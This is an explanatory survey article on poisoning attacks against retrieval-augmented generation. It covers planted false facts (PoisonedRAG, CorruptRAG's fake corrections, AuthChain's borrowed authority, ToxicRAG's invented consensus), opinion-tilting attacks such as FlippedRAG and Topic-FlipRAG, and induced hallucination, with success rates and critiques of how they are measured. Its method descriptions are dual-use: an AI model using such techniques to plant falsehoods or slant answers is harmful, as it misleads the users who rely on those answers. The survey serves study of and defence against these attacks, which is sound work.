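# Attack objectives against retrieval-augmented generation: false facts, biased opinions and induced hallucinations

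## What is retrieval-augmented generation, and what can an attacker make it do wrong?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of building question-answering systems in which software searches a collection of documents for text relevant to the question, and a language model writes an answer from the results. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trace the technique to the AI research team at Facebook (now Meta), which introduced it in 2020. A language model working alone can draw only on its training data, which goes out of date. When that data doesn't cover a question, the model may produce a plausible but false answer, which researchers call hallucination. With RAG, an operator can add a document and have the system answer from it the same day, without retraining.

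This arrangement also lets outsiders influence the answers by getting a document into the collection, without modifying the model. Security researchers call this poisoning. Most of their work concerns attackers who want the system to state a particular falsehood. Some concerns attackers who want to bias its answers on contested questions, and newer work concerns attackers who want it to produce false or unsupported content, with little concern for what that content is.

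### One question through the system

A RAG system has three main parts: a corpus of documents, a retriever that selects text from the corpus for a given question, and a generator, which is the language model that writes the answer. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, a guide for software developers, uses the question "When did we go to the moon?" to show how selection works, and the same question can illustrate the whole process.

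Before it takes any questions, the system cuts each document in the corpus into chunks, pieces of bounded length that it stores and retrieves as units. OpenAI's default is 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with 400 tokens of overlap between neighbouring chunks, so a sentence cut at one boundary normally appears whole in the next chunk. Other systems use much smaller chunks. In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested poisoning against a system they had first tuned for accuracy, which led them to use chunks of 128 tokens. Chunk size is a compromise, because large chunks bury the relevant point among other material and small ones can break up its meaning.

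The system then builds an index, a record of each chunk that the retriever can compare with a question. The index may hold word counts or embeddings. BM25, a standard method that uses word counts, scores a chunk higher the more often the question's words occur in it, adjusting for the chunk's length and how common each word is. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a piece of text, so that related texts get lists that are close together. According to OpenAI's *Vector embeddings*, the company's text-embedding-3-small model produces 1,536 numbers per text by default.

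One can picture each list as an arrow in space. Cosine similarity, the usual measure of closeness, compares the directions of two arrows $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings have many more than two dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same. If the question were at (1, 0), a chunk at (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.8 and a chunk at (0.28, 0.96) would score 0.28.

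Word overlap and embeddings can rank the same texts in opposite orders. OpenAI scores three sentences against the moon question:

| What the sentence is about | Word overlap | Embedding similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eating a tasty moon cake | 40% | 28% |
| Neil Armstrong, first on the moon | 27% | 43% |
| The date of the first lunar landing, July 1969 | 0% | 65% |

Ranking by word overlap puts the sentence about cake first and the only sentence that answers the question last, because the latter uses "lunar landing" where the question uses "moon". Many systems therefore combine the two methods, including the hosted search tool described in OpenAI's *File search*. Some also add a reranker, a second model that re-orders the first selection more carefully.

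Neither score measures truth. A sentence that gave the wrong year for the moon landing would be just as relevant to the topic and would presumably score about as well.

The system passes the highest-ranked chunks, called the top-k, to the generator. Hu and colleagues set k to 3; OpenAI's retrieval interface returns up to 10 results by default and allows up to 50. The system puts these chunks and the question into one prompt, and the model composes an answer from the chunks and what it learned in training. Here it would reply that the landing took place in July 1969. Each result comes with its score and source file, so the application can show the source under the answer. Hu and colleagues point out that such references make answers look trustworthy, and that an attacker can exploit this trust. A claim taken from a planted document would still have an accurate reference to that document.

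### What the attacker can and cannot do

A threat model is a researcher's set of assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In the usual one for RAG poisoning, the attacker can only add documents to a source that the system reads. The *RAG Poisoning* entry in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, likewise describes adversaries placing manipulated documents in a location that the system indexes. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which set the pattern for much of the later work, explains that an attacker could edit pages if the corpus comes from Wikipedia or publish a site if it comes from the open web, and that an insider could add documents to a company's private collection. The paper cites an earlier estimate, which its makers considered conservative, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia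 documents, although a targeted attack needs only a few.

The attacker cannot change the model, and can add to the corpus but not read the rest of it or delete anything, a restriction that *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) calls insert-only access. The scenario worries people partly because the attacker needs so little access, which is probably also part of why it dominates the literature. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 64 papers whose main contribution was an attack, and in 42 of them the attacker plants content before retrieval.

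Studies differ more in what the attacker knows. The standard terms come from computer security. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, defines a white-box attack as one where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attack as one where the attacker has minimal or no knowledge, but can perhaps send queries and see the results. Anything in between is grey-box. Papers on RAG use these terms differently. The white-box attacker of Zou and colleagues can read the retriever's parameters but has no access to the generator or the corpus, which would make the attack grey-box by NIST's definition. Their black-box attacker cannot even query the retriever, while Tran and colleagues let a black-box attacker query it and see what it returns. Hu and colleagues assume the least capable attacker, who knows nothing of the system's internals, cannot query it, and can only prepare documents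 and wait for the system to take them in. A success rate "in the black-box setting" therefore means little unless the reader knows which of these attackers the study assumed.

The white-box case can arise in practice because some RAG software ships with a publicly available retriever, whose parameters anyone can download. Zou and colleagues also invoke Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its workings secret. On that view, systems should be tested against an informed attacker, even if most real attackers know less.

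### Two conditions for success

To change the answer to a target question (one whose answer the attacker has set out to change), a poisoned passage has to get through both halves of the system. Zou and colleagues call the two requirements the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The passage must rank among the top-k for the question, since the generator never sees anything else. And once there, it must lead the generator to the answer that the attacker wants. *ToxicRAG* (2026) restates the pair for an attacker who may plant only one document per question. For one planted passage the two combine as a product:

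$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{answer changes} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

As a hypothetical example, if the retriever selects an attacker's passage 90% of the time, and the passage sways the generator in 60% of those cases, the attack succeeds 54% of the time (0.9 × 0.6). Because the two rates are multiplied, a defender needs to push only one of them towards zero.

The conditions can conflict. Zou and colleagues give the extreme case of a passage that only repeats the target question. The retriever would select it because it matches the question perfectly, but it contains no claim that could alter the answer.

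The size of the corpus matters less than one might expect, because the generator receives only the few chunks that are retrieved. Zou and colleagues planted just five passages per target question in a corpus of 2,681,468 clean texts. But if a generator receives three chunks and one of them is planted, the attacker has supplied a third of its evidence, however large the corpus is.

Ordinary features of a working system make the retrieval condition harder to meet than this suggests. Chunking may cut a planted passage in two. The user may word the question in a way the attacker did not foresee, or the system may reword it. OpenAI, for example, offers automatic rewriting that turns a polite request for the height of the main office building into "primary office building height". If the system has a reranker, the passage must also pass a second selection. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026)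 includes this step in its formal model of the attack. In OpenAI's file search, the model decides when to search, and if it answers without searching, nothing in the corpus can affect the answer.

The generation condition also has a weakness as a definition. Zou and colleagues define it for a passage that is alone in the prompt, reasoning that a passage that works alone is more likely to work alongside others. This suits a single false fact, which one passage can state, but it suits a contested question less well, because several passages may together shift an answer that none of them would have moved much alone.

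### Three aims, three tests

**Factual falsification** aims to make the system give a chosen wrong answer to a question that has a right one. Zou and colleagues illustrate it with the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and the target answer "Tim Cook". The attack success rate is the share of target questions for which the system gives the target answer. Papers check for that answer in different ways. Hu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the response contains the target answer as a string of characters. This check is easy to run and reproducible, but it would count a response that mentioned Tim Cook only to deny that he runs OpenAI. *ToxicRAG* replaces the string match with a judgment about meaning, which should avoid that mistake but makes the result depend on the judge.

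**Opinion bias** is the aim of shifting the system's answer on a contested question towards one side. *Confundo* uses the example of whether AI benefits humanity. The system it tested discussed both good and bad effects without poisoning, but argued that AI does not benefit humanity when poisoned. A string match can't identify a wrong answer here because there isn't one. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) object to using attack success rate on such questions for this reason, since the measure presupposes a definite error. The planted documents can also be factually correct, as in the attack that Yang and colleagues study, where they all argue for the same side.

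The success test is therefore that the answer takes the side the attacker chose, and someone or something has to judge sides. Hu and colleagues use a sentiment classifier, a model that labels text as positive or negative in tone. Tone is an imperfect stand-in for position: an answer can support a policy while dwelling gloomily on the problem that the policy addresses. Yang and colleagues have a language model label each answer as for, neutral or against, code the labels as +1, 0 and −1, and take the average as a stance score:

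$$s=\frac{1}{|Q'|}\sum_{q\in Q'} v(a_q),\qquad v(a_q)\in\{+1,0,-1\}$$

Here $a_q$ is the answer to question $q$, $v(a_q)$ is its code, and $Q'$ is the set of questions that received a usable answer. Five answers for, three neutral and two against give a score of +0.3. $Q'$ excludes questions whose answers were refusals, were blocked by a content filter, or could not be labelled by the judging model, because coding these as 0 would make a system that had stopped answering look balanced. Yang and colleagues intend the score to apply only to a set of answers, since a lean across a whole set of controversial questions may be a sign of manipulation but a single answer in favour of something is not. One limitation is that ten neutral answers get the same score, zero, as five for and five against.

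**Hallucination induction** aims to make the system produce false or unsupported content. The attacker specifies a correct answer to suppress, rather than a particular wrong answer to insert as in falsification. Hu and colleagues, who introduced this as an objective for RAG poisoning, give the example of a question about how to fold a quilt. The clean system gave step-by-step instructions, while the poisoned one gave an irrelevant response. Their test requires that the right answer be absent from the response and that a hallucination detector, a separate model trained to spot unsupported content, flag the response. The second condition is awkward when the generator has faithfully repeated a planted falsehood, because the retrieved text then does support the answer, and it is arguable whether to call it a hallucination.

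A 60% success rate on one of these tests and a 90% rate on another do not by themselves show which attack is stronger, because the tests count different responses as successes. Suppose the attacker wants the system to name Tim Cook as head of OpenAI, but the poisoned system names someone who is neither Cook nor the actual head. The falsification attack has failed, yet the same response meets the first half of the test for hallucination induction and may well meet the second.

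### Other aims and other maps

An attacker may also use poisoning to make the system refuse legitimate questions. The attacker may tie the planted text to a hidden trigger, so that it takes effect only when a query contains certain words, or may plant instructions for the model to follow instead of information to repeat.

Surveys also classify the objectives in other ways. Tran and colleagues divide attacks into those on accuracy, fairness and privacy. Accuracy attacks are either targeted, seeking a chosen output for designated questions, or untargeted, degrading answers broadly. Falsification is a targeted accuracy attack in this scheme. Opinion bias has no obvious place in it, because fairness attacks are defined as those that create disparities between demographic groups. Xu and colleagues use the traditional security triad of integrity, availability and confidentiality. Falsification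 and opinion bias count as attacks on integrity because they push the system towards content that the attacker chose. Hallucination induction fits less well, because the attacker doesn't choose most of the content. *SafeRAG*, a Chinese-language benchmark by Liang, Niu and colleagues (2025), classifies attacks by the kind of text that the attacker plants: passages with only part of the answer, passages that contradict the good evidence, disguised advertising, and false safety warnings that lead the model to refuse.

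Across all of these, Xu and colleagues also distinguish attacks on a list of questions known in advance from attacks on whatever people may later ask about a person, product or topic. They place 31 of the 64 attack papers in the second group, which also includes attempts to extract unknown private records. Only 2 of the 56 defence papers they reviewed address that group.

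## How do planted documents make a system state a chosen falsehood?

PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues posted in 2024 and presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, was the first systematic demonstration that a handful of planted passages can make a RAG system give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. Its standard version plants five passages per question, while attacks from 2025 and 2026 plant one. One passage can be enough because of how language models handle conflicts between a document and their training, and between documents.

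### The attacker's objective

The attacker picks $M$ target questions, $Q_1$ to $Q_M$, and a wrong answer $R_i$ for each. Zou and colleagues write the goal as an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\Gamma}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{I}\big(\mathrm{LLM}(Q_i;\,\mathcal{E}(Q_i;\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma))=R_i\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the clean corpus, $\Gamma$ is the full set of planted passages, and $\mathcal{E}(Q_i;\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)$ is the set of top-k passages that the retriever selects for $Q_i$ from the two combined. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the system's answer matches the target answer and 0 otherwise. Its average over all the target questions is the attack success rate.

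An attacker who can see neither the corpus nor the generator cannot compute or maximise this quantity. Zou and colleagues therefore try to meet the retrieval and generation conditions separately, and give each planted passage two parts. One part makes the passage resemble the question so that the retriever ranks it highly, though this resemblance also makes the passage easier to detect. The other part states the false claim in ordinary prose. In the white-box version, the attacker also uses the retriever's parameters to tune the retrieval part.

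The researchers tested each part separately. On Natural Questions, a standard question set with a Wikipedia corpus, the retrieval part alone took almost every place in the top five but produced the target answer for only 3% of questions. The claim alone took 48% of the places and succeeded for 69% of questions. Together they succeeded for 97%. On HotpotQA, a Wikipedia-based set whose questions often require combining several facts, the claim alone took 99% of the places and succeeded for every question. The retrieval part seems to matter only where the claim doesn't resemble the question closely enough to be retrieved.

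### Five passages in a corpus of millions

The main experiment used 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three datasets. These were Natural Questions, with a corpus of 2.7 million texts, HotpotQA, with 5.2 million, and MS-MARCO, with 8.8 million drawn from web documents. With Google's PaLM 2 as the generator and no access to the retriever, an attacker who planted five passages per question succeeded 97% of the time on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO. In the same black-box setting, success rates across eight generators, including GPT-4 and several open models, ranged from 88% to 99%. Rates were similar, at 94% to 100%, with a larger corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages.

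Zou and colleagues also asked the poisoned system 1,000 unrelated questions. The black-box passages were among the top five retrieved for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers, so an operator who spot-checked the system with ordinary questions would probably not notice the attack.

Access to the retriever's parameters helped surprisingly little. On HotpotQA with PaLM 2, the white-box attack did slightly worse than the black-box one (94% against 99%). The researchers suspect that tuning the planted text to the retriever slightly damages its meaning.

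These rates somewhat overstate the attack's effect. Without an attack, the system correctly answered only 70% of the questions from Natural Questions, 80% from HotpotQA and 83% from MS-MARCO. On the rest, the attacker had no correct answer to displace, which is presumably easier. The automatic check also slightly overcounted successes in most cases. For GPT-4 on Natural Questions, it counted 97% of attacks as successes, while the researchers counted 92% when they read the answers themselves. In one disputed case, GPT-4 had repeated the false claim only to reject it.

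A larger qualification is that the system retrieved five passages per question and the attacker had planted five, so on Natural Questions 96% of the retrieved text came from the attacker. The 97% therefore measures how often a generator repeats a falsehood that no other document contradicts. When Zou and colleagues attacked an agent, a system that can search several times and reason between searches, the success rates were 72%, 58% and 52% on the three datasets.

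### When a document contradicts the model's training

A planted falsehood may conflict with what the generator learned in training, even if no other document contradicts it. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) calls this a context-memory conflict and distinguishes it from an inter-context conflict, in which the retrieved passages contradict each other.

Generators follow retrieved documents over their training partly because operators instruct them to. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, the model had standing instructions to answer from the retrieved passages and to say it didn't know if it couldn't find the answer. RAG is meant to let new text override old training, and a generator that rejected every document that contradicted its training would be useless for news or a company's latest price list. The generator also can't tell from the disagreement alone whether a document is a genuine update or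 a lie.

*ClashEval* (2024) was an early attempt to measure how models resolve conflicts between their own answers and a document. When the model was right and the document wrong, Claude Opus adopted the document's answer 31% of the time, Gemini 1.5 49% and GPT-4o 61%. When the document was right and the model wrong, the three models followed the document in 86% to 90% of cases. So they did not follow documents blindly, but GPT-4o still gave up a correct answer more often than it kept one.

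Newer models seem even more compliant. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 factual questions, each preceded by one sentence stating a false answer. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the false answer about 98% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99% of the time, and Llama 4 Maverick, the most resistant model, did so about 85% of the time.

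These two studies can't show a trend, because the *ClashEval* figures cover only questions that the model could answer by itself. GPT-5.5 could answer just 62% of the questions in the newer study, and a model that doesn't know the answer has no correct answer to keep. But this lack of knowledge explains very little of GPT-5.5's behavior. In a variant of the test, the prompt included the answer that GPT-5.5 had given without any document. The model still switched to the false answer 98% of the time, whether its own answer had been right or wrong.

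The models resisted more when Jeripity Venkata put the model's own answer in the conversation as an earlier turn, then introduced the contradicting sentence. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 84% of the time in this setup. The rate was 71% for well-known facts (as measured by Wikipedia page views) and 95% for obscure ones. Claude's figures were nearly the same. Most RAG systems retrieve before the model has answered anything, so they are closer to the first arrangement, in which the models usually followed the false sentence even when the fact was well known.

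Instructions had the largest effect. When told to use only the document, all five models adopted the false answer essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer 6% of the time and Claude 8%, though DeepSeek V3 still did so 71% of the time. Much of the models' apparent preference for retrieved text therefore comes from following the prompt. An operator can't simply use the second instruction all the time, because retrieval is useless if the system ignores the documents.

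The wording of the document also matters. Older studies disagreed about whether models keep to their training when a document contradicts it, and Jeripity Venkata traces the difference to how the researchers made their false documents. In one study they swapped a name inside an existing passage, and models kept to their training about 47% of the time. In another they used fluent passages written around the false answer, and models followed these about 96% of the time. A swapped name clashes with the details around it, a problem that a passage written for the purpose avoids. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that this explanation rests on comparing other people's experiments, but it fits the success of poisoning attacks, in which language models usually write the passages from scratch.

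It is less clear which facts models hold on to most firmly. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) finds that models resist contrary documents more when a fact is more changeable, and that changeability predicts this resistance better than popularity does. Jeripity Venkata found that popularity mattered, but that the frequency of edits to a subject's entry in the Wikidata database did not. The two findings may be compatible, because Jeripity Venkata's questions were mostly about stable facts, such as who directed a film. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges this limitation, along with the use of artificial sentences, since findings from such tests do not reliably carry over to working RAG systems.

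There is also no settled account of what happens inside the model when a document conflicts with its memory. Some researchers have identified attention heads (components that move information between parts of a text) that favour the document, and other heads that favour memory. *Memory vs. Context?* cites later evidence that these heads can swap roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, so adjusting a single head may not reliably steer a model towards either source.

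### One passage among five

An attacker who plants a single passage faces a harder problem, because the other retrieved passages may contain the right answer. Zou and colleagues measured how much harder by fixing the number of planted passages among the five that the generator received. These are the black-box success rates:

| Planted passages out of five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
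| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The number of planted passages matters, but one planted passage against four others still produced the chosen falsehood about half the time. Part of the reason is that the other four often contain little about the answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had GPT-4o-mini examine the top five passages for each of 50 Natural Questions items in an unpoisoned system. For most questions, fewer than three of the five supported the correct answer.

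The CorruptRAG attack plants one passage, written as a correction, that mentions the right answer but describes it as outdated. Clean passages would normally be evidence against the false claim, but a generator that accepts the correction can treat them all as outdated too. Zhang and colleagues attribute this effect to language models' tendency to favor recent information.

Two variants of the attack, one built on a fixed template and one that a language model had rewritten as ordinary prose, had success rates of 84% to 98% against four GPT models on the same three datasets. PoisonedRAG, limited to a single passage, had success rates of 52% to 83% in the same tests.

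With GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, the retriever selected the single PoisonedRAG passage 99% of the time and the attack succeeded 69% of the time. By the product rule, the attack therefore succeeded in about 70% of the cases where the passage was retrieved (0.69 / 0.99). For the rewritten CorruptRAG passage, the retrieval rate was 98% and the success rate 95%, which gives about 97%. Retrieval was no better, so the whole improvement came from the generator's response to the text. Zhang and colleagues also report similar success rates for CorruptRAG as the number of retrieved passages grew from 5 to 30, which would be unexpected if the generator's answer depended only on how many passages supported each side.

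CorruptRAG assumes that the attacker knows the right answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could get it by asking the system the question beforehand. This seems to conflict with their assumption that the attacker cannot query the language model, but for most factual questions the attacker could look the answer up.

### Borrowed authority

*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced AuthChain, which relies on apparent authority. Its single document attributes the false claim to a suitable institution and gives it a recent date. It also connects all the people, places and events that the question mentions. This helps when a question takes several steps to answer, because clean passages often cover only one step each, so a document that covers them all looks more complete.

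Across six generators, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, success rates on the usual three datasets averaged 87.0% for HotpotQA, 81.5% for MS-MARCO and 77.8% for Natural Questions. Using only the authority or only the connected account gave a success rate about 18 percentage points lower than using both.

Chang and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of authority. They took 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without documents and made false documents by replacing the right answer in real ones. Then they added signs of authority to the false documents and compared the two versions when mixed with correct documents. When half of the documents were correct, GPT-4o gave the false answer 18% of the time with the plain version and 56% with the version that had signs of authority. When three quarters were correct, the figures were 2.5% and 46%.

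Authority may not account for all of this large difference. The plain documents were swapped-answer documents, which models tend to resist, and the added text presumably restated the false answer as well as attributing it to someone. A fairer control would have added the same amount of text supporting the false answer without attributing it to an institution.

AuthChain's success rates with GPT-3.5 fell from 74–90% to 54–61% when the target question followed three rounds of related dialogue. Chang and colleagues suggest that the earlier dialogue may have supported the right answer. They tested only factual questions, mainly against public sources such as Wikipedia, and acknowledge that results might differ for specialised collections with strict content checks.

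### Apparent consensus

*ToxicRAG*, from September 2026, combines correction with authority. In its planted document, invented new events overturn the accepted answer, and a whole group of institutions is presented as agreeing on the new one. Clean passages still outnumber this single document, but it appears to represent many sources.

With one planted document per question, success rates were 86% to 91% on Natural Questions, 74% to 80% on HotpotQA and 61% to 63% on MS-MARCO. The best earlier attack in the comparison had success rates 0 to 11 percentage points lower. The tests used 100 questions per dataset and four small open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, as generators.

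These experiments were a much weaker test of retrieval than the earlier ones because the researchers did not index the full corpora. For Natural Questions, they kept only 115 to 127 of 2.7 million clean passages and added 100 planted documents, one for each question, so nearly half of the collection was planted. The HotpotQA collection had 200 clean passages. On MS-MARCO, which had a larger collection of 9,139 clean passages, a planted document reached the top five for only 66% of questions. The success rate of 61% to 63% was therefore close to the maximum possible, and the main obstacle was getting the planted documents retrieved. The success rate held fairly steady in HotpotQA collections of up to 100,000 passages, but these were also samples, and the researchers state explicitly that their results do not describe retrieval over complete corpora.

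The attack's lead over earlier attacks is also uncertain, because each figure comes from a single run and the attacks may have been tested on different samples of questions. For Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, the attack's success rate was 88% in the main comparison but 71% in a separate experiment in the same paper that appears to use identical settings. This 17-point gap is larger than the attack's lead over the next-best attack on that dataset, which was 5 to 9 points depending on the generator.

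It is also unclear whether the apparent consensus makes the attack succeed. When the researchers varied the requested number of institutions from 5 to 25, the success rate barely changed. They suggest the effect may already have levelled off at five, and do not claim to have shown that the named authorities cause the model to rely on the text. A test with one institution, or none, would be more informative.

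### The same attack in different hands

Studies of new attacks usually re-run older ones for comparison, so one can check how stable the numbers are. In August 2026, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, re-ran several one-document attacks on eight models. Three research groups have now tested one-document attacks with GPT-4o as the generator, the same three datasets, the same retriever and the top five passages. The ranges run across the datasets:

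| Attack | Zhang and colleagues | Chang and colleagues | Zhurekbay and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PoisonedRAG, one passage | 52–67% | 25–54% | 25–44% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten variant | 85–89% (own attack) | not tested | 36–57% |
| AuthChain | not tested | 81–88% (own attack) | 38–67% |

CorruptRAG and AuthChain both had far higher success rates in their designers' own tests than in the re-run by Zhurekbay and colleagues. One known difference is that the re-run kept only questions that the clean system had answered correctly, which removes the easy targets. This can't explain the whole gap. If the clean system had got 30 of the 100 Natural Questions items wrong, as in the original PoisonedRAG test, and CorruptRAG had succeeded on all 30, removing them would lower its success rate on that dataset from 85% to 79% (55 out of 70). The re-run found 44%. The rest of the gap may come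 from the generator's instructions, the exact text of the planted passages or changes to GPT-4o itself, but the published results aren't enough to tell which.

All these tests also index each planted passage whole, and most use the wording the attacker expected for the target question, so they may overstate the attack's success against a system in real use.

On GPT-5.5, the newest model in the re-run, AuthChain succeeded for 29% to 47% of questions, less than on GPT-4o, but CorruptRAG succeeded for 69% to 91%, considerably more than on GPT-4o. One possible explanation for the increase is that newer models more readily accept that their knowledge is out of date, which would be useful when the update is real. Zhurekbay and colleagues did not test this explanation.

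The order was different on small open models. AuthChain matched or beat CorruptRAG on both Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in the re-run, and it also beat CorruptRAG on Natural Questions and HotpotQA in the *ToxicRAG* experiments. Those experiments used only small models, so it is unknown whether an appeal to consensus would work as well on a model such as GPT-5.5, which was misled by apparent corrections much more often than by apparent authority.

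## How can answers on contested questions be tilted, even with true statements?

A question such as "Should abortion be legal?" has no single right answer, and a RAG system's reply depends on which arguments the retriever selects. An attacker can influence the reply by changing that selection, even when every document involved is accurate. Some attacks make existing documents for one side rank higher, and others add more documents for that side.

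### Promoting documents, adding documents and amplifying stereotypes

In *FlippedRAG*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe an attack that uses documents already arguing for the attacker's side. The attacker leaves the argument in each document as it was, but adds a short piece of text so that the retriever ranks the document higher for the target question. The added text works better if the attacker knows what the retriever ranks highly, so the attacker queries the system many times and uses the responses to build an approximate copy of its retriever. The attacker can query the system without limit and modify a few documents in the corpus, but knows nothing about the models inside.

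*Topic-FlipRAG* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea from one question to a whole topic. People curious about binge-watching may ask whether it is addictive, whether it is relaxing or what others think of it, and an attacker can't predict the wording. So Topic-FlipRAG edits a document to rank well for many related questions, while keeping its stance and most of its text. Here too, the attacker can query the system and see which documents its answers refer to.

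Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, object that editing existing documents requires write access to the database and knowledge of the subject, which few attackers have. This objection is weaker for a system that reads Wikipedia, the example Gong and colleagues give, because anyone can edit most of its pages.

Wu and Saxena propose an attack that only adds documents. The attacker publishes new passages where the system will collect them, but cannot query the system and does not know the retriever or the rest of the corpus. The passages are meant to be accurate, well written and all on the same side, and if enough of them reach the top-k, they crowd out the other views. Yang and colleagues also add documents, in experiments mainly meant to test a defence. The closest precedent they identify is one mode of BadRAG, a 2024 attack that presented selected facts but relied on a trigger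 in the question.

The Bias Retrieval Reward Attack (2025) instead aims to amplify social stereotypes about gender or race. According to Wu and Saxena, it alters passage embeddings directly, and converting the altered embeddings back into text can introduce factual errors. The attacker presumably needs the system's embedding model or a good substitute. The attack fits the category Tran and colleagues call fairness attacks. The measures used for contested questions don't suit it, because a stereotype can influence an answer that takes no side.

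### Measuring a tilt

In the strongest attack that Yang and colleagues ran on their main generator, Claude Opus 4.8, the average stance score was +0.373 over 209 usable answers. Supporting answers were coded +1, neutral answers 0 and opposing answers −1, so the system gave 78 more supporting answers than opposing ones (0.373 × 209 ≈ 78). The same score could come from 120 supporting, 47 neutral and 42 opposing answers, or from 78 supporting, 131 neutral and no opposing answers.

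The two promotion studies use the same three labels but compare each answer with the one the system gave before the attack. They code the labels as 0, 1 and 2 and report the average change, which both call average stance variation. Chen and colleagues count a move towards the attacker's side as positive and a move away from it as negative, while Gong and colleagues count only the size of the change.

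All of these measures depend on a language model to label the answers. The three labels are also coarse, so an answer that shifts from mild to strident support keeps the same label.

The polarization score of Wu and Saxena is continuous and needs no labels. It starts from a small set of passages that answer the same question from different viewpoints (eight in their experiments). Since the topic is the same throughout, the researchers reason, the main difference among the embeddings should be the side that each passage takes. A standard technique called principal component analysis finds the direction in which the embeddings are most spread out, and the score is a passage's position along that direction:

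$$u=\underset{\|u\|=1}{\arg\max}\ \operatorname{Var}\big(u\cdot E(d_1),\dots,u\cdot E(d_J)\big),\qquad \mathrm{PS}(d)=u\cdot E(d)$$

Here $d_1$ to $d_J$ are the starting passages, $E(d)$ is the embedding of passage $d$, and $u$ is a vector of length 1 along the axis of greatest spread.

A two-dimensional example shows why ordinary retrieval offers no protection. Suppose the question is at (1, 0), a supporting passage at (0.8, 0.6) and an opposing one at (0.8, −0.6). The passages differ only in the vertical direction, so $u$ is (0, 1) and their polarization scores are +0.6 and −0.6. Both have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the question, so a retriever that ranks by similarity alone would rank them equally. It would also rank five such passages from one side as highly as a mixture.

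The calculation doesn't determine which end of the axis means "for", so someone has to read the passages to find out. Stance also may not be the largest difference among the passages. To check whether the polarization scores reflect stance, Wu and Saxena had GPT-5.2 rate 350 passages on 50 questions on a seven-point scale from strongly opposing to strongly supporting. The average rank correlation between the ratings and the scores was 0.91, where 1 would mean identical ordering. That is a close match, but it is based on only about seven passages per question and on a model's ratings. Wu and Saxena rely on earlier work for evidence that such ratings agree with human ones.

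### How far promotion moves the answers

Chen and colleagues tested 30 topics from ProCon.org, a website that sets out arguments for and against contested proposals, in a corpus of about 500,000 documents. They modified 3 to 10 documents per topic, and the system passed three passages to the generator. With Llama 3 8B as the generator and the widely used retriever Contriever, 16 of the 30 answers (53%) moved towards the attacker's chosen side. A move from opposing to neutral counts as a success, so these answers did not necessarily reverse.

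Across four retrievers and three generators, the success rate ranged from 30% to 57%. It was lowest, at 30% to 40%, with the newest retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-4B. Some answers would have shifted without an attack, because language models vary their answers. When an unpoisoned system answered the same questions twice, 7% to 10% of answers counted as successes.

Without the approximate copy of the retriever, the attack on Contriever and Llama 3 moved 13 answers towards support or 12 towards opposition, compared with 16 in each direction with the copy. An attacker who couldn't query the system would therefore have kept most of the effect.

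Planting more modified documents, from one up to ten, increased the attack's success, but the gains slowed after three because three documents can already fill all the places for retrieved documents in the prompt. Enlarging the corpus from 2,000 to 100,000 documents reduced success only slightly.

FlippedRAG was not clearly stronger than simpler methods. When the target was support, PoisonedRAG, adapted to push opinions instead of false facts, succeeded on 57% of topics and FlippedRAG on 63%. When the target was opposition, the rates were 67% and 53%. The 63% is uncertain because the paper elsewhere reports 53%, or three topics fewer, for what looks like the same test. Chen and colleagues' evidence that their attack is harder to detect is stronger than their evidence that it is more powerful.

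GARAG, an attack designed to push answers away from the truth, succeeded on only 10% to 13% of topics after the researchers adapted it for opinion attacks. They explain that any wrong answer satisfies its original aim, whereas an opinion attack has to produce an answer that favors a particular side. They add that GARAG normally uses information from inside the retriever and generator, which a black-box attacker doesn't have, so the low rate may be due as much to missing access as to the difficulty of the aim.

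Gong and colleagues had GPT-4o write up to 40 questions on each of more than 80 ProCon topics, phrased as users might ask them. They then edited the five least relevant documents for the attacker's side of each topic. With Contriever as the retriever, that side's share of the top three results rose by 22 to 26 percentage points.

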